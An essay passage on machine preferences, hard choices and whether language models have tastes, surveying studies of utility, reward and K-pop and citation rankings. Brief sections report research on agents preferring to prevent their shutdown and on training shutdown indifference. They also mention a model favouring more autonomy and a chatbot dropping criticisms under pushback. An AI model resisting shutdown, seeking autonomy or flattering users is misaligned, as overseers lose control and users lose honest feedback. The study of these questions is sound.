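No model can predict every choice of someone who does not always choose the same way. Suppose that a viewer has a usual favourite in every pair of films and picks it 90 per cent of the time. If we ask her about the same pairs a month later, she will repeat her earlier choice when she picks her favourite both times or slips both times, which happens with probability

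$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82.$$

Suppose a person chooses her usual favourite 90 per cent of the time. A model that had learned all her favourites would match 90 per cent of her choices. She would match her own earlier choices less often, because a slip on either occasion can make the two answers differ. So when researchers divide a model's accuracy by a person's own consistency, the result can exceed 1. For this model, it would be about 1.1.

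The dataset that Peng and colleagues used gives some idea of the size of the difference. In an earlier test on it, twins were 72 per cent accurate, which was 88 per cent of the people's own consistency, so the people must have been about 82 per cent consistent. The twins were therefore about 10 points below the people's consistency. If all the questions had worked like the pairs of films, a perfect model would have been 90 per cent accurate, and the twins would have been 18 points below it. Many of the questions had more than two answers, so this is only a rough guide.

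A developer can estimate how much of the remaining error more data would remove by giving the model more and more of a person's answers until it stops improving. Suppose a model correctly predicts 70 per cent of our viewer's choices after ten answers, 78 per cent after a hundred and 80 per cent after a thousand, then improves no further. Of the original 30 points of error, 10 came from having too few answers and 10 come from her own slips. The other 10 come from the model's design, which may have no feature for the sea, for example, and more answers will not remove them.

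The twins seem to have had this last kind of problem. Going from 14 facts about a person to more than 500 answers raised their accuracy by 0.002, so 500 more answers of the same sort would probably not help much. Answers closer to the subject of the new questions might help, and so might a model that made better use of the answers.

High consistency can also make a person's answers seem easier to predict than they are. If we repeat a question in the same words, any effect of the wording will be the same both times. High consistency therefore shows that a model can learn to predict answers to that wording of the question, but not that it will do equally well when the question is worded differently.

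### How well people predict each other

A model shouldn't be expected to know a person's taste perfectly, since her own friends don't. In *Making Sense of Recommendations* (2019), Yeomans, Shah and colleagues had people predict which jokes someone else would find funny, and compared them with an algorithm that used only joke ratings from that person and others. The algorithm was more accurate than strangers, friends and family members, even though it could not understand the jokes, which should have given humans an advantage. People were still reluctant to rely on it, partly because they felt they understood better how a human would arrive at a recommendation.

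The algorithm's advantage is consistent with the example of humour and suspense. A husband may know his wife well, but he has seen her react to a limited number of jokes, whereas the algorithm can use the reactions of thousands of people who laughed at the same ones. He might better predict her reaction to a joke about her brother, which nobody else has rated.

Relatives also have to predict which treatments a patient would accept when she is too ill to say. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed studies in which patients said what they would want in imaginary situations, and the people who would decide for them tried to guess their answers. The guesses were right about two-thirds of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the person for the role, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

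Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a language model trained on a patient's own writings and past decisions could help predict which treatments the patient would want. They argued for building such a system but did not test one. A fair test would need more than a comparison with relatives' overall accuracy. If two-thirds of patients would refuse a certain treatment, a program that always answered "refuse" would be right as often as the relatives in those studies, but wrong about every patient who wanted the treatment. A husband who guessed badly on average might still have known that his wife wanted it.

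## Whether a machine can hold preferences that no single score captures

So far, the machine's task has been to predict what a person prefers. But a machine that books a holiday or steers a car must also favour some options over others. A quick argument that its preferences must fit on one scale is that a computer only does arithmetic, so its preferences come down to numbers, and any two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

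This argument rests on a confusion between numbers inside the machine and numbers that score the options. Suppose a program stores three boxes of ornaments as 0, 1 and 2. Given any two, it picks the one that follows the other, counting 0 as following 2. So it picks 1 over 0, 2 over 1, and 0 over 2. Every step is arithmetic, yet no utility function can represent these choices because they form a cycle. Another program might work out the traveller's two totals for each trip and report a preference only when both totals favour the same trip. It would report no preference between Lisbon and Barcelona.

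If the argument worked, it would also apply to people. Neuroscientists can measure how many times a second a brain cell fires, but nobody infers from this that Sartre's student must have ranked his options. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) quotes the neuropsychologists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv, who write that "value doesn't sit in the brain waiting to be used". Even if they are wrong and the brain does store a value for each option, researchers would have to find that out by experiment and couldn't deduce it from the fact that firing rates are numbers.

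A language model computes a probability for each word it might write next, so if we ask it to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona, there is a number for each city. But Lisbon's number may change if we name the cities in the other order or replace Barcelona with Rome. A utility function needs one number for Lisbon that stays the same whatever it is compared with. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that seven language models made circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, that no single utility function can explain, no matter how much noise is added to it.

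### One reward for every goal

A better argument starts from how people design these machines. Goodman points out that developers can train a system only if they can measure its success with a single number. In reinforcement learning, that number is the reward the agent receives after each action, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of this reward. If this "reward hypothesis" is right, a single number can express any goal a person might have.

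*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the goals for which the reward hypothesis is true. It treats a goal as a set of preferences among histories and gambles between histories, where a history is the whole sequence of what an agent observes and does. For the hypothesis to hold, these preferences must meet five conditions. The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's: the preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change the preference between them.

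The fifth condition concerns time. If the same event $t$ comes before two histories, the preference between them must keep its direction, and its strength must change by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 that depends only on the event. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when some reward $r$ and discount $\gamma$ give every history $h$ a utility such that

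$$u(t \text{ followed by } h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Suppose two delivery routes are worth 10 and 6 to a robot, but it must first recharge, which carries a reward of −1 and a discount of 0.9. The routes are then worth 8 and 4.4 in total, so the gap between them shrinks from 4 to 3.6. Recharging first would shrink the gap between any two routes by the same factor.

Some ordinary goals fail this condition. A music assistant that should never play the same genre twice in a row has to prefer folk after jazz and jazz after folk, so no fixed reward for each song can produce the right preferences. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that rewards of this kind cannot express some tasks, and Bowling and colleagues trace one type of failure to the fifth condition. The designer can easily fix the music assistant's case by including the previous song in what the assistant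 observes.

Goals with a limit attached are harder to capture in a single score. For example, a taxi company might want its driverless cars to go as fast as possible, provided that their average safety margin doesn't fall below zero.

| Driving style | Speed | Safety margin | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Aggressive | 8 | −2 | No |
| Cautious | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Half moderate, half cautious | 4 | 2 | Yes |
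| Half aggressive, half cautious | 5.5 | 1 | Yes |

The company prefers moderate driving to aggressive driving, but when we mix each equally with cautious driving, it prefers the mixture with aggressive driving. Bowling and colleagues use an example like this to show that such goals break the condition about mixing gambles. A programmer can still write the company's rule in a line or two, so a machine can follow preferences that no single reward captures, even when those preferences rank every option.

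Incommensurable options violate the first condition, completeness, which allows two options to be ranked equally but not left unranked. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper, concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals under which all options can be compared. These results show what a designer gives up by using a single reward, but they don't show that every designer has to use one.

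### Why an optimiser finds nothing hard

Wang argues that current AI agents can't recognise a hard choice because their designers built them to optimise. He calls this the Identification Problem and reviews the methods engineers use when an agent has several objectives.

The most common method is a weighted sum. A self-driving car typically chooses its path by giving each candidate a single score that combines safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and Wang remarks that nobody defends the results as an ethical judgment about how to distribute risk. Whatever the weights, either one path has the best score or several tie for it, so the sum cannot represent two paths that compare the way Lisbon and Barcelona do.

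Engineers can instead list the undominated options, meaning those that no other option beats on one objective without doing worse on another. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues did this with policies for allocating donated livers in the United States. They simulated hundreds of policies and compared them by total deaths, differences in access between regions, the distance organs travelled and how ill the recipients were. They discarded the dominated policies and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

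Wang doesn't object to that use of the list, but policymakers can't use it to identify which of the remaining choices are hard. Suppose one policy prevents a thousand more deaths than another, and the other shortens the average journey by a kilometre. If they are otherwise alike, neither dominates the other, although hardly anyone would hesitate between them. The list can also include two policies that people consider exactly equal.

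Another idea is to measure how uncertain an agent's output is. If it gives two options probabilities of $p$ and $1-p$, the usual measure is the entropy,

$$H = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

An even split has an entropy of 1, the maximum, and a split of 10 to 90 has an entropy of 0.47. But an agent may also split evenly when it chooses between identical tins of soup, or when it has no information about either city. As with the ambiguous choices in preference data, the entropy doesn't distinguish these cases.

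Wang concludes that behaviour alone cannot clearly distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. That is true of a single measurement, but the small-improvement test uses several. If an agent with plenty of information still chose each option about half the time after one of them had been repeatedly improved by small amounts, that would be good evidence that it had no ranking of the two.

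Wang's main worry is practical. Experts on ethics might agree that efficiency and fairness both matter, but that no exact weighting of them is correct. An agent with any single set of weights would then fail to match the experts' values. He admits that people have long let ordinary software make decisions without expecting it to recognise hard choices, but he thinks the problem becomes more noticeable as AI agents do more general work with less supervision.

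### Reward models that must agree

Wang's remedy uses Hájek and Rabinowicz's account of hard choices, in which more than one ranking is permissible. He imagines an agent with several reward models that weight the same objectives slightly differently. If they all score one option higher, the agent prefers it. If they all score the options equally, the agent is indifferent. If they disagree, the agent treats the choice as hard. Engineers call such a group of models an ensemble and usually settle its disagreements by a vote, but Wang wants to preserve them.

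The agent would treat Lisbon and Barcelona exactly as the traveller does, with or without a discount, if one of its models gave beauty a weight of 0.4 and another gave it 0.6. So nothing about computers prevents them from having preferences with the same structure as hers.

The designer has to choose the range of weights carefully, though. Suppose a shopper always values two apples as much as three oranges. She is then indifferent between three apples plus four oranges and one apple plus seven oranges, and models that use her rate of exchange will score the two bundles equally. If the designer adds a model that values apples slightly more, the ensemble will classify this as a hard choice, although she is only indifferent. Benavoli and colleagues recovered several utility functions from a simulated person's choices, which suggests that a designer could learn the range from data.

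Learning from data introduces another source of disagreement. If a developer trains each model on a different small sample of a woman's choices, the models may disagree because each had too little data, and the agent will then consult her about choices she finds easy. Wang insists on distinguishing uncertainty about the right weights from the absence of any single right set. A developer could look for this difference by adding data, which should reduce disagreement due to small samples but not disagreement due to her own conflicting criteria.

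Wang explores the ensemble as a concept but doesn't test it. Ruth Chang, the philosopher whose idea of parity was discussed earlier, leads a project to build a system with a similar purpose. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes it as a one-year project using simplified "toy" models. One intended use is recruitment, where the system would flag a hard choice between candidates, ask the hiring committee which values matter most in that case, and use the answer to shape later decisions.

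### Agents trained to leave options unranked

Some existing agents behave as if they do not rank certain options. The philosopher Elliott Thornley wanted agents that would not resist being switched off. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he had shown that, under standard assumptions about preferences, an agent will choose to prevent its shutdown if it expects to do more good by staying on. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of action of the same length, so that they have no preference about when they are switched off.

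From 2024, Thornley and his colleagues tried this with simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. Each run ends after a set number of moves unless the agent steps on a button that delays the shutdown. The agent gets more reward for collecting more of the coins available in a run of the length it chose, and less if it keeps choosing the same length. The best strategy is therefore to vary the length at random and collect as many coins as possible each time. The trained agents came close to this. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others extended the work to language models in 2026.

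Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers three. An agent that has learned the strategy perfectly picks each length half the time. If we add a fourth coin to the long run, the agent still picks each length half the time, although within a long run it always takes four coins rather than three. The small-improvement test checks for this pattern, which can't be reproduced by giving each run a single score.

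The developers produced this pattern by training the agent with a single number as its reward. So an agent's choices may not rank its options even when the reward it was trained on ranks everything. The agent's total reward does still rank whole series of runs, but the agent chooses among individual runs, and no utility function represents those choices. A more serious objection is that the agent may not find any choice hard. It has learned to vary its choices, but nothing in the experiment requires it to weigh one run against another as the traveller weighs her two cities.

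### Settling a hard choice

People can sometimes resolve a hard choice as well as recognise it. Sartre's student might think for a week, learn nothing new and end up preferring to fight. Wang describes this as a person remaking himself by changing what he cares about. Tossing a coin would have given the student a plan but no preference. Wang argues that an AI agent could pick an option at random or ask somebody, but could not resolve the choice by changing its objectives as people do, because no known technology lets it do so. He calls this limitation the Resolution Problem.

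Chang explains the same ability in terms of reasons. When two options are on a par, the reasons the world gives us do not settle which to choose, but we can create a further reason by committing to one. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* describes Chang's example of choosing a partner. A person who commits to Harry makes him the best partner for her. If she instead drifts into a relationship with him, he remains on a par with Tom and Dick. Chang thinks a machine can predict such a commitment but can never make one.

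Chang therefore wants machines to hand hard choices back to people. In *Human in the Loop!*, she argues that a machine may toss a coin when its options are uncertain, incomparable or vague, but that the fact that two options are on a par never by itself permits this. Wang thinks a coin toss is perfectly appropriate for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona. He also points out that a self-driving car can't stop to consult its passenger whenever it faces a hard choice in traffic.

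Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, presents Chang's view that something is lost if a machine decides, even when neither option is worse. She compares the machine to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career, spouse and city. Each choice may be reasonable, but the child becomes the person her parents wanted.

Goodman argues that some choices are beyond AI for philosophical reasons that no engineering advance can remove. His example is an employer who wants a hiring algorithm to treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of algorithmic fairness, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three attractive conditions are generally incompatible. Goodman concludes that some of the definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one. But the proof shows only that the employer must give something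 up. People often clearly prefer one option even when it requires a sacrifice, as Wang's own point about undominated lists shows.

Goodman also argues that machine learning cannot handle hard choices because training needs an objective with a single value. But that value can measure the program's errors instead of the worth of the options. A developer could collect choices that people have labelled "first is better", "second is better", "equal" or "hard", and train a program to predict the labels. Training would minimise one number, the program's total error, and the program could still answer "hard".

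Wang accepts that this is possible in principle but doubts that it is practical, because few people can reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. Current language models struggle with a related task. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two models on descriptions of preferences that left some bundles of goods unranked. The models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", although they answered every matching question correctly when the description did rank the bundles.

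The Resolution Problem has less support than the Identification Problem. Wang says he relies on experts in taking the machine's inability as a fact and can't rigorously prove it. He knows that some programs modify their own reward models, but he replies that people designed the procedures for doing so and that the changes serve people's purposes. This difference is real, but it doesn't obviously affect what the programs can do. A daughter's later change of priorities is still her own even if her parents raised her to question their values because they wanted an independent child.

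A programmer can easily write a program that forms a preference where it had none. Suppose the traveller's agent compares the cities using every weight on beauty from 0.4 to 0.6 and finds that some weights favour Barcelona and others favour Lisbon. It picks Barcelona and then discards every weight below 0.55. Barcelona now beats Lisbon at all the remaining weights. Even with the small discount, the closest totals are 6.2 for Barcelona and about 6.0 for Lisbon. The agent will choose consistently from now on, although it has learned nothing new about either city.

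Wang would object that the agent hasn't deliberated. The objection is convincing if the agent only picked Barcelona at random and remembered the result. But if it followed a rule about which weights to discard, the rule seems to have favoured Barcelona from the start, so the choice was not really hard.

The student faces the same dilemma. If he had a reason to care more about fighting, that reason already favoured leaving, and if he had none, his change of heart looks arbitrary. Chang answers that a commitment creates its own reason. Someone who accepts this still has to explain why a lasting change in a machine's weights could not create one too. One possible explanation is that responding to reasons requires intentionality, which means having thoughts that are about something, and Wang holds that no known AI has it. The inability would then come from lacking such thoughts rather than from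 having a numerical objective.

Part of Chang's view holds even if machines can make commitments of their own. In the Cherwell interview, she says that they can't make our commitments for us. Other people can't either. If a woman's sister chooses a career for her, the sister may choose well, but the woman has not yet committed herself to anything.

Wang is also unsure whether developers should want machines to resolve hard choices. An agent that can revise its objectives may stop pursuing ours, and its decisions may become harder to explain. But if people ever hold AI agents responsible for their decisions, it would be awkward to blame them for a random choice.

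### Agents that act by themselves

Wang's main examples are programs that optimise, such as the car's path planner. He sets language models aside because he thinks they don't really choose. When someone asks a model about Lisbon and Barcelona, it predicts what a decision-maker would write, and it has no objective of its own to enjoy the seafood or save money. This is a reasonable description of a chatbot whose advice the traveller can ignore, but it is less convincing for an agent that compares fares, books a flight and pays for it. Wang grants that such agents "can take actions directly", but replies that they have the same structure as other language models.

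That reply doesn't distinguish them from the car. Wang treats the car as a decision-maker because it selects the path it then follows, even though it has no desire to reach its destination. The booking agent likewise selects the trip that the traveller then takes. Both machines choose if selecting among real options and acting on the result is enough, but neither does if choosing requires wanting something for oneself.

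Counting the booking agent as a decision-maker weakens Wang's claim that all current AI agents face the Identification Problem. He derives the problem from optimisation and concedes that the derivation may not apply directly to language models. For them, he relies on the observation that no study has shown a model identifying options as incommensurable. The models' failures to answer "can't decide" support him, but the models were misreading a description of preferences, so these failures do not show whether their own choices contain gaps.

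The Resolution Problem is also different for an agent that keeps notes between tasks. After a long comparison of the two cities, it could write that it will give architecture more weight, then choose accordingly next month without further training. But it might only be following an instruction it wrote itself. We could test this by deleting the note and seeing whether the agent still favours architecture, though a person who completely forgot a commitment might not keep it either.

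## Whether language models have tastes of their own

A booking agent that picks Lisbon may only be following its user's wishes. To find out whether a language model has tastes of its own, we have to see what it chooses when nobody has told it what to like. A single answer is weak evidence, because a chatbot will almost always name a favourite season when asked.

### What behaviour would count

Suppose a model says that it prefers autumn to spring. If it switches to spring when we reword the question or list the seasons in the other order, its answer depends more on the question than on any taste of its own. A model with a taste should also keep its preference when a user merely objects, though a good argument may change its mind, as sometimes happens with people who have definite tastes. Never changing its answer would not show that it has a taste, since a program that can print only the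 word "autumn" would do the same.

A taste also has to exclude something. If a reader praises every poem, we learn nothing about what she likes. A model's choices are better evidence of taste if they sometimes differ from those of most people and most other models. A model has processed a huge amount of text about what people enjoy, so when it picks the popular option, it may only be reflecting the option's popularity in that text. A taste doesn't have to be unusual, though, since a person's favourite song can also be the most popular song in the country.

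### Consistent choices in large models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models on 500 written outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each question asked which of two outcomes the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would seem indifferent. They then fitted utilities with the bell-curve model and checked whether these predicted the same language model's other choices.

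The predictions were better for larger models, and circular preferences were rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle. Random choices would produce circles in 25 per cent of triples, because three comparisons can come out in eight ways and two of those are circular.

In the experiment closest to taste, the models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Their forced choices between lettered options therefore partly predicted their free answers.

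Mazeika and his colleagues also found that larger models had more similar utilities, which they attribute to overlapping training text. The models may all have learned the same summary of human opinion. But many of the outcomes concerned politics or human welfare, and people with very different tastes in music may agree that a famine is bad.

Models seem to differ more over everyday choices. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) studied nine models' choices of flights, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's favourites settled quickly over repeated questions and mostly stayed the same when the wording or order changed. Yet the models agreed little with one another, even about their top choices. This is some evidence of stable likings that are not simply the average. The prices that models put on things may be less stable. *Would a Large Language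 Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred from models' choices how much extra they would pay for features of a hotel room. Llama's prices for a view and a higher floor shifted noticeably with the wording of the questions, and in one run GPT-4o's price for a higher floor was close to zero.

### Forced answers and changing jobs

Mazeika and colleagues' most notorious result is that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked the same model to compare lives in 11 countries on two answer scales. It favoured some countries over others when it had four possible answers, none of them neutral, but chose "No preference" for every pair when they added that option. They conclude that such outputs are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms".

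The neutral answer might be mere politeness, since a chatbot has probably learned to say that all lives are equal. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such a preference when asked outright. Under the small-improvement test, if GPT-4o were only breaking ties when forced to choose, one extra American life should be enough to change its choice. An exchange rate of ten to one suggests that it wasn't enough, but that rate comes from curves fitted to many choices, so it depends on the curves being accurate.

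Many other models avoid choosing if they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when researchers asked 24 models to state their preferences and let them answer that they had none or that it depended, the models gave one of those answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. If the researchers had forced a choice, they would have recorded a preference in all of those cases.

The task in which a question is asked can also affect a model's answer. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between countries while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no task. Some questions were about taste, such as which country has better "vibes" or a more interesting culture. Others were factual, such as which has a higher life expectancy. For each model and question, the researchers compared every pair of settings.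 The choices differed significantly in 37 per cent of these 300 comparisons, when chance alone would account for about 5 per cent.

The gap between the average ranks of richer and poorer countries changed by 1.9 places out of 15 on questions of taste, but only 0.4 on factual ones. Rewording the questions had a much smaller effect than changing the task. In a second experiment, with 50 outcomes, the models kept the broad order of their preferences, but the rate at which they would exchange one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

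This doesn't show that the models have no tastes. A ghostwriter may call Brazil the coolest country in a teenager's video and Switzerland the coolest in a newspaper, because she is choosing words for other people. To find out what she likes, we would ask her when she isn't working, or look at where she goes on holiday. This is harder with a chatbot, which is almost always working. Even asking without a task slanted the answers, and all five models ranked richer countries higher than they did on average across the settings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* suggests that a single model may have several rankings, and that its repeated choices mix them.

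Models are also inconsistent when they act for someone else. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models put numbers on a described person's preferences among flights, apartments and hotels, and no single utility function fitted the answers. This is a problem for a traveller who relies on such an agent, but it is little evidence of what the model itself likes.

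### Preferences among tasks

Developers have begun to test which work their models prefer. Anthropic included a welfare assessment in its April 2026 system card, or safety report, for the model Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Task Preferences*, an online summary of that part of the card, the company had models choose between two tasks at a time from a set of 3,600 artificial tasks. How helpful, harmless and difficult a task seemed best predicted every model's choices. Mythos Preview's choices had the strongest correlation with difficulty. It was also the first model with a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more autonomy.

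Anthropic trains its models to be helpful and harmless, so a model that picks helpful tasks may have learned only which tasks it is supposed to pick. The preference for difficulty is more interesting because the company had less obvious reason to teach it, although training on hard problems might have produced it. A preference that comes from training can still be genuine, just as one that comes from a person's upbringing can.

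The companion summary *Model Welfare* reports that Mythos Preview was harder to nudge than earlier models, which is relevant to whether its preferences hold up under pushback. But Trhlik and colleagues cite an Anthropic system card in which a model's preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how.

### Models as K-pop critics

In *Understanding Machine Taste* (October 2026), Wang, Pan and colleagues looked for taste in its most familiar sense. They collected 373 songs and 278 music videos by 14 K-pop girl groups. Six versions of audio models compared the songs, and 28 versions of vision models compared the videos with the sound removed. Each version compared every pair of works by the same group ten times, five in each order, and the researchers ranked the works by their wins.

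They measured agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if all the judges give the same ranking. It is misleading to compare $W$ between six judges and 28, because judges who rank at random score $1/m$ on average, where $m$ is the number of judges. We can convert it into the average correlation between two judges' rankings,

$$\bar\rho = \frac{mW-1}{m-1}.$$

| Works | Model versions | $W$, lowest to highest group | Average correlation |
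|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | 6 | 0.137 to 0.427 | −0.04 to 0.31 |
| Videos | 28 | 0.470 to 0.769 | 0.45 to 0.76 |

The vision models therefore largely agreed about the videos, but many of the 28 versions were closely related, so their agreement is less impressive. The audio models barely agreed about the songs. One version ranked aespa's "Hold On Tight" second out of 30, and two others ranked it last.

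That could mean each audio model has its own taste, or just that their choices are noisy. The rankings from the two versions of Qwen3-Omni, one of which reasons at length before answering, had a correlation of −0.09. If Qwen3-Omni has a taste in songs, the two versions do not share it. To tell taste from noise, the researchers would have to check whether each version produced the same ranking under a different prompt, but they used only one prompt for songs and one for videos.

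Those prompts also described the model as an experienced critic and "a devoted, long-time fan" of the group, and asked which work was better made, not which gave it the strongest thrill. A model could answer that question without liking either song, just as the professional can recognise a good sherry without enjoying it. It could also answer by predicting what such a critic would say.

Songs that ranked high did not tend to have videos that ranked high. The average correlation between an audio model's ranking and a vision model's was 0.06. Different models judged the songs and the videos, so this doesn't make any model inconsistent, and a person can also love a song and be bored by its video. Wang and colleagues also compared the vision models' joint ranking with the number of YouTube views about a week after release. The correlation was 0.66 for aespa, 0.41 for TWICE and 0.36 for IVE, and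 only the first was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The researchers collected no human judgments of the works, so we can't say how far the models' rankings differ from those of an average viewer.

### Scientific taste and citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) claim that a model can learn to recognise promising research. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential long-term impact, and measure impact by expected citations. From 2.1 million papers, they made 720,341 pairs matched by field and date, with one paper in each pair cited far more than the other. They then trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts.

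The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it whichever paper came first, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. Training raised their best model's score from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent, slightly above GPT-5.4 Thinking's 81.6. The trained model scored 83.1 per cent on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. It also chose the paper with better peer-review scores in 88.5 per cent of pairs from a machine-learning conference. The improvement remained when both papers in a pair had links to the same academic, so recognising famous names does not fully explain it.

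This is an impressive forecast of what a community will approve, but it is harder to call it a taste. An experienced scientist can predict that everyone will cite a paper and still find it dull, whereas in training any judgment that departs from the citations counts as a mistake. The model is in much the same position as Sibley's man, who worked out which objects other people call delicate.

Tong and colleagues appeal to Hume's standard of taste, the joint verdict of good critics. Citations are a poor substitute for that verdict, since people also cite a paper to criticise it or because it supplied a handy method. Peer reviewers are closer to Hume's critics, and the model's success at predicting their scores suggests it has learned some of what they look for. On Hume's view, it might then have some good taste without liking anything. The researchers admit that citations can miss papers that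 become influential only much later, which are the ones a scientist with unusually good taste might spot.

They also trained a second model to propose ideas the first would favour. Three other language models preferred its proposals to those it made before training 81.5 per cent of the time. But when the researchers used a judge with no training on citations, the figure was still 73 per cent. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning what language models prefer. Nobody has carried out the proposed research.

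We could test for a taste more directly by asking such a model which of two papers it would rather work on and, separately, which it expects to be cited more. If its choices differed from its forecasts in the same way week after week, the forecasts could not explain the difference.

### Taste as rejection

Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argued in November 2026 that AI will never have good taste. In his view, people with good taste find most things intolerable. Tolstoy felt "an irresistible repulsion and tedium" when he read *Hamlet* and *Macbeth*, and Nabokov was contemptuous of Dostoevsky, Faulkner and Hemingway. A chatbot, by contrast, praises spring to one user and autumn to another, which Romero takes to mean that it likes neither. He sent his essay to the model Fable 5.2, which made five criticisms and withdrew them all when he argued back.

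He thinks companies won't change this, because a model with exacting standards would eventually tell a customer that his favourite film is bad, and a business that wants to please everybody will not risk that.

This may be a good explanation of how chatbots behave, but it describes a limit on what companies want to sell. Romero says that AI is "not intrinsically incapable" of discernment, and one of his readers objected that he had described how to build a model with taste. Magazines pay editors to reject most submissions, so a publisher might want a model that does the same. Many models also have publicly available parameters, so a hobbyist with nothing to sell could train one to express contempt for Hemingway.

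His experiment with Fable 5.2 is also ambiguous. He says that none of the five flaws survived the slightest scrutiny. If so, the model was right to withdraw them. To test whether it gives in to pressure, he would have to defend a real flaw with bad arguments and see whether the model still withdraws its criticism.

Romero is right that many tests give models little chance to reject anything. A model that has to choose between two songs must turn one down, but it can't answer that both are awful. Researchers could allow that answer and check whether the model still rejects the same songs when a user says he loves them. But having a taste doesn't require disliking many things. Someone who enjoys nearly every pastry in a café and likes the cardamom one best has a definite preference.

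### Felt pleasure

Even if a model passed every one of these tests, some people would deny that it had a taste, because it would not enjoy anything. Kant based judgments of beauty on felt pleasure. Functionalists, however, define each kind of mental state by what causes it, how it affects other states, and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, enjoying a song is being in the state that makes someone replay it, look for similar songs and get annoyed when someone else turns it off. A machine with a state that did all of this would enjoy the song too. Critics reply that a machine could have such a state and feel nothing.

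It seems reasonable to say that liking something requires feeling pleasure. Some people hear music normally but get no pleasure from it, and it would be odd to insist that they like it. The requirement works less well for good taste, because it would exclude a professional who judges sherry well but dislikes it. It also wouldn't exclude machines as such, since a machine that felt pleasure would meet it.

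Evidence about feeling is hard to interpret. *Model Welfare* reports that Anthropic used probes, simple programs that detect representations of emotion concepts in a model's internal activity. The probes' readings correlated with the preferences expressed by the model, Mythos Preview. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict models' utilities from their internal activity. Researchers could go further by suppressing the activity a probe detects and checking whether the model's choices change. If the choices did change, that activity would play part of the role that, for functionalists, makes a state a feeling. A critic could still object that a model may represent an emotion without feeling it, as a novelist can represent grief without grieving.

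Asking the model doesn't settle the matter either. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's Opus 5 estimated a 41 per cent chance that its interests matter morally, but lowered this to between 15 and 35 per cent after reading a draft of its own system card and other internal documents. A model is trained on many people's descriptions of their feelings, so it can write similar descriptions whether or not it has feelings. Such descriptions would be harder to dismiss if they came from a model that had never processed any text about feelings.

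### A body

In *Wine-tasting*, Lewin (2026) points out that a chatbot cannot smell or taste, which seems to rule out any taste in wine except one learned from reviews. But Lewin also thinks instruments could measure a wine better than any human. A mass spectrometer can detect aromas too faint for a person to smell, and a machine can measure acid and sugar separately, whereas tasters often confuse their effects. Human judges can also be inconsistent. In one well-known test, the same judges gave completely different assessments of the same wine when it appeared in three different groups.

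A functionalist would say that a nose matters because it supplies information, which an instrument can also do. Those who think taste depends on having a body can answer that bodily needs also shape what we like. People like sugar partly because their bodies need energy, and a spectrometer has no such need. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine's liking for sweet wine would be much like ours, but a weaker reason to deny that a machine could have tastes in prose or mathematics, where hunger hardly matters.

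If having a taste required a particular sense, some people could not have certain tastes. Someone born without a sense of smell may have no preference between two perfumes, but she can have a favourite poet. If it required only a body with senses, robots would meet the requirement, and perhaps a driverless car would too.

Experiments can show whether a model's preferences come from the thing itself or from what people have written about it. The K-pop study partly tested this by giving models the audio of each song without its title. If processing a recording counts as experience, this also meets Wollheim's demand that we judge works at first hand. The study instructed the models not to identify the songs, but they may have recognised famous ones anyway. New recordings that nobody has reviewed, or chemical readings from unreleased wines, would make a better test. If a model ranked these recordings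 or wines the same way every time, it could not have copied the ranking from critics.

### A personal history

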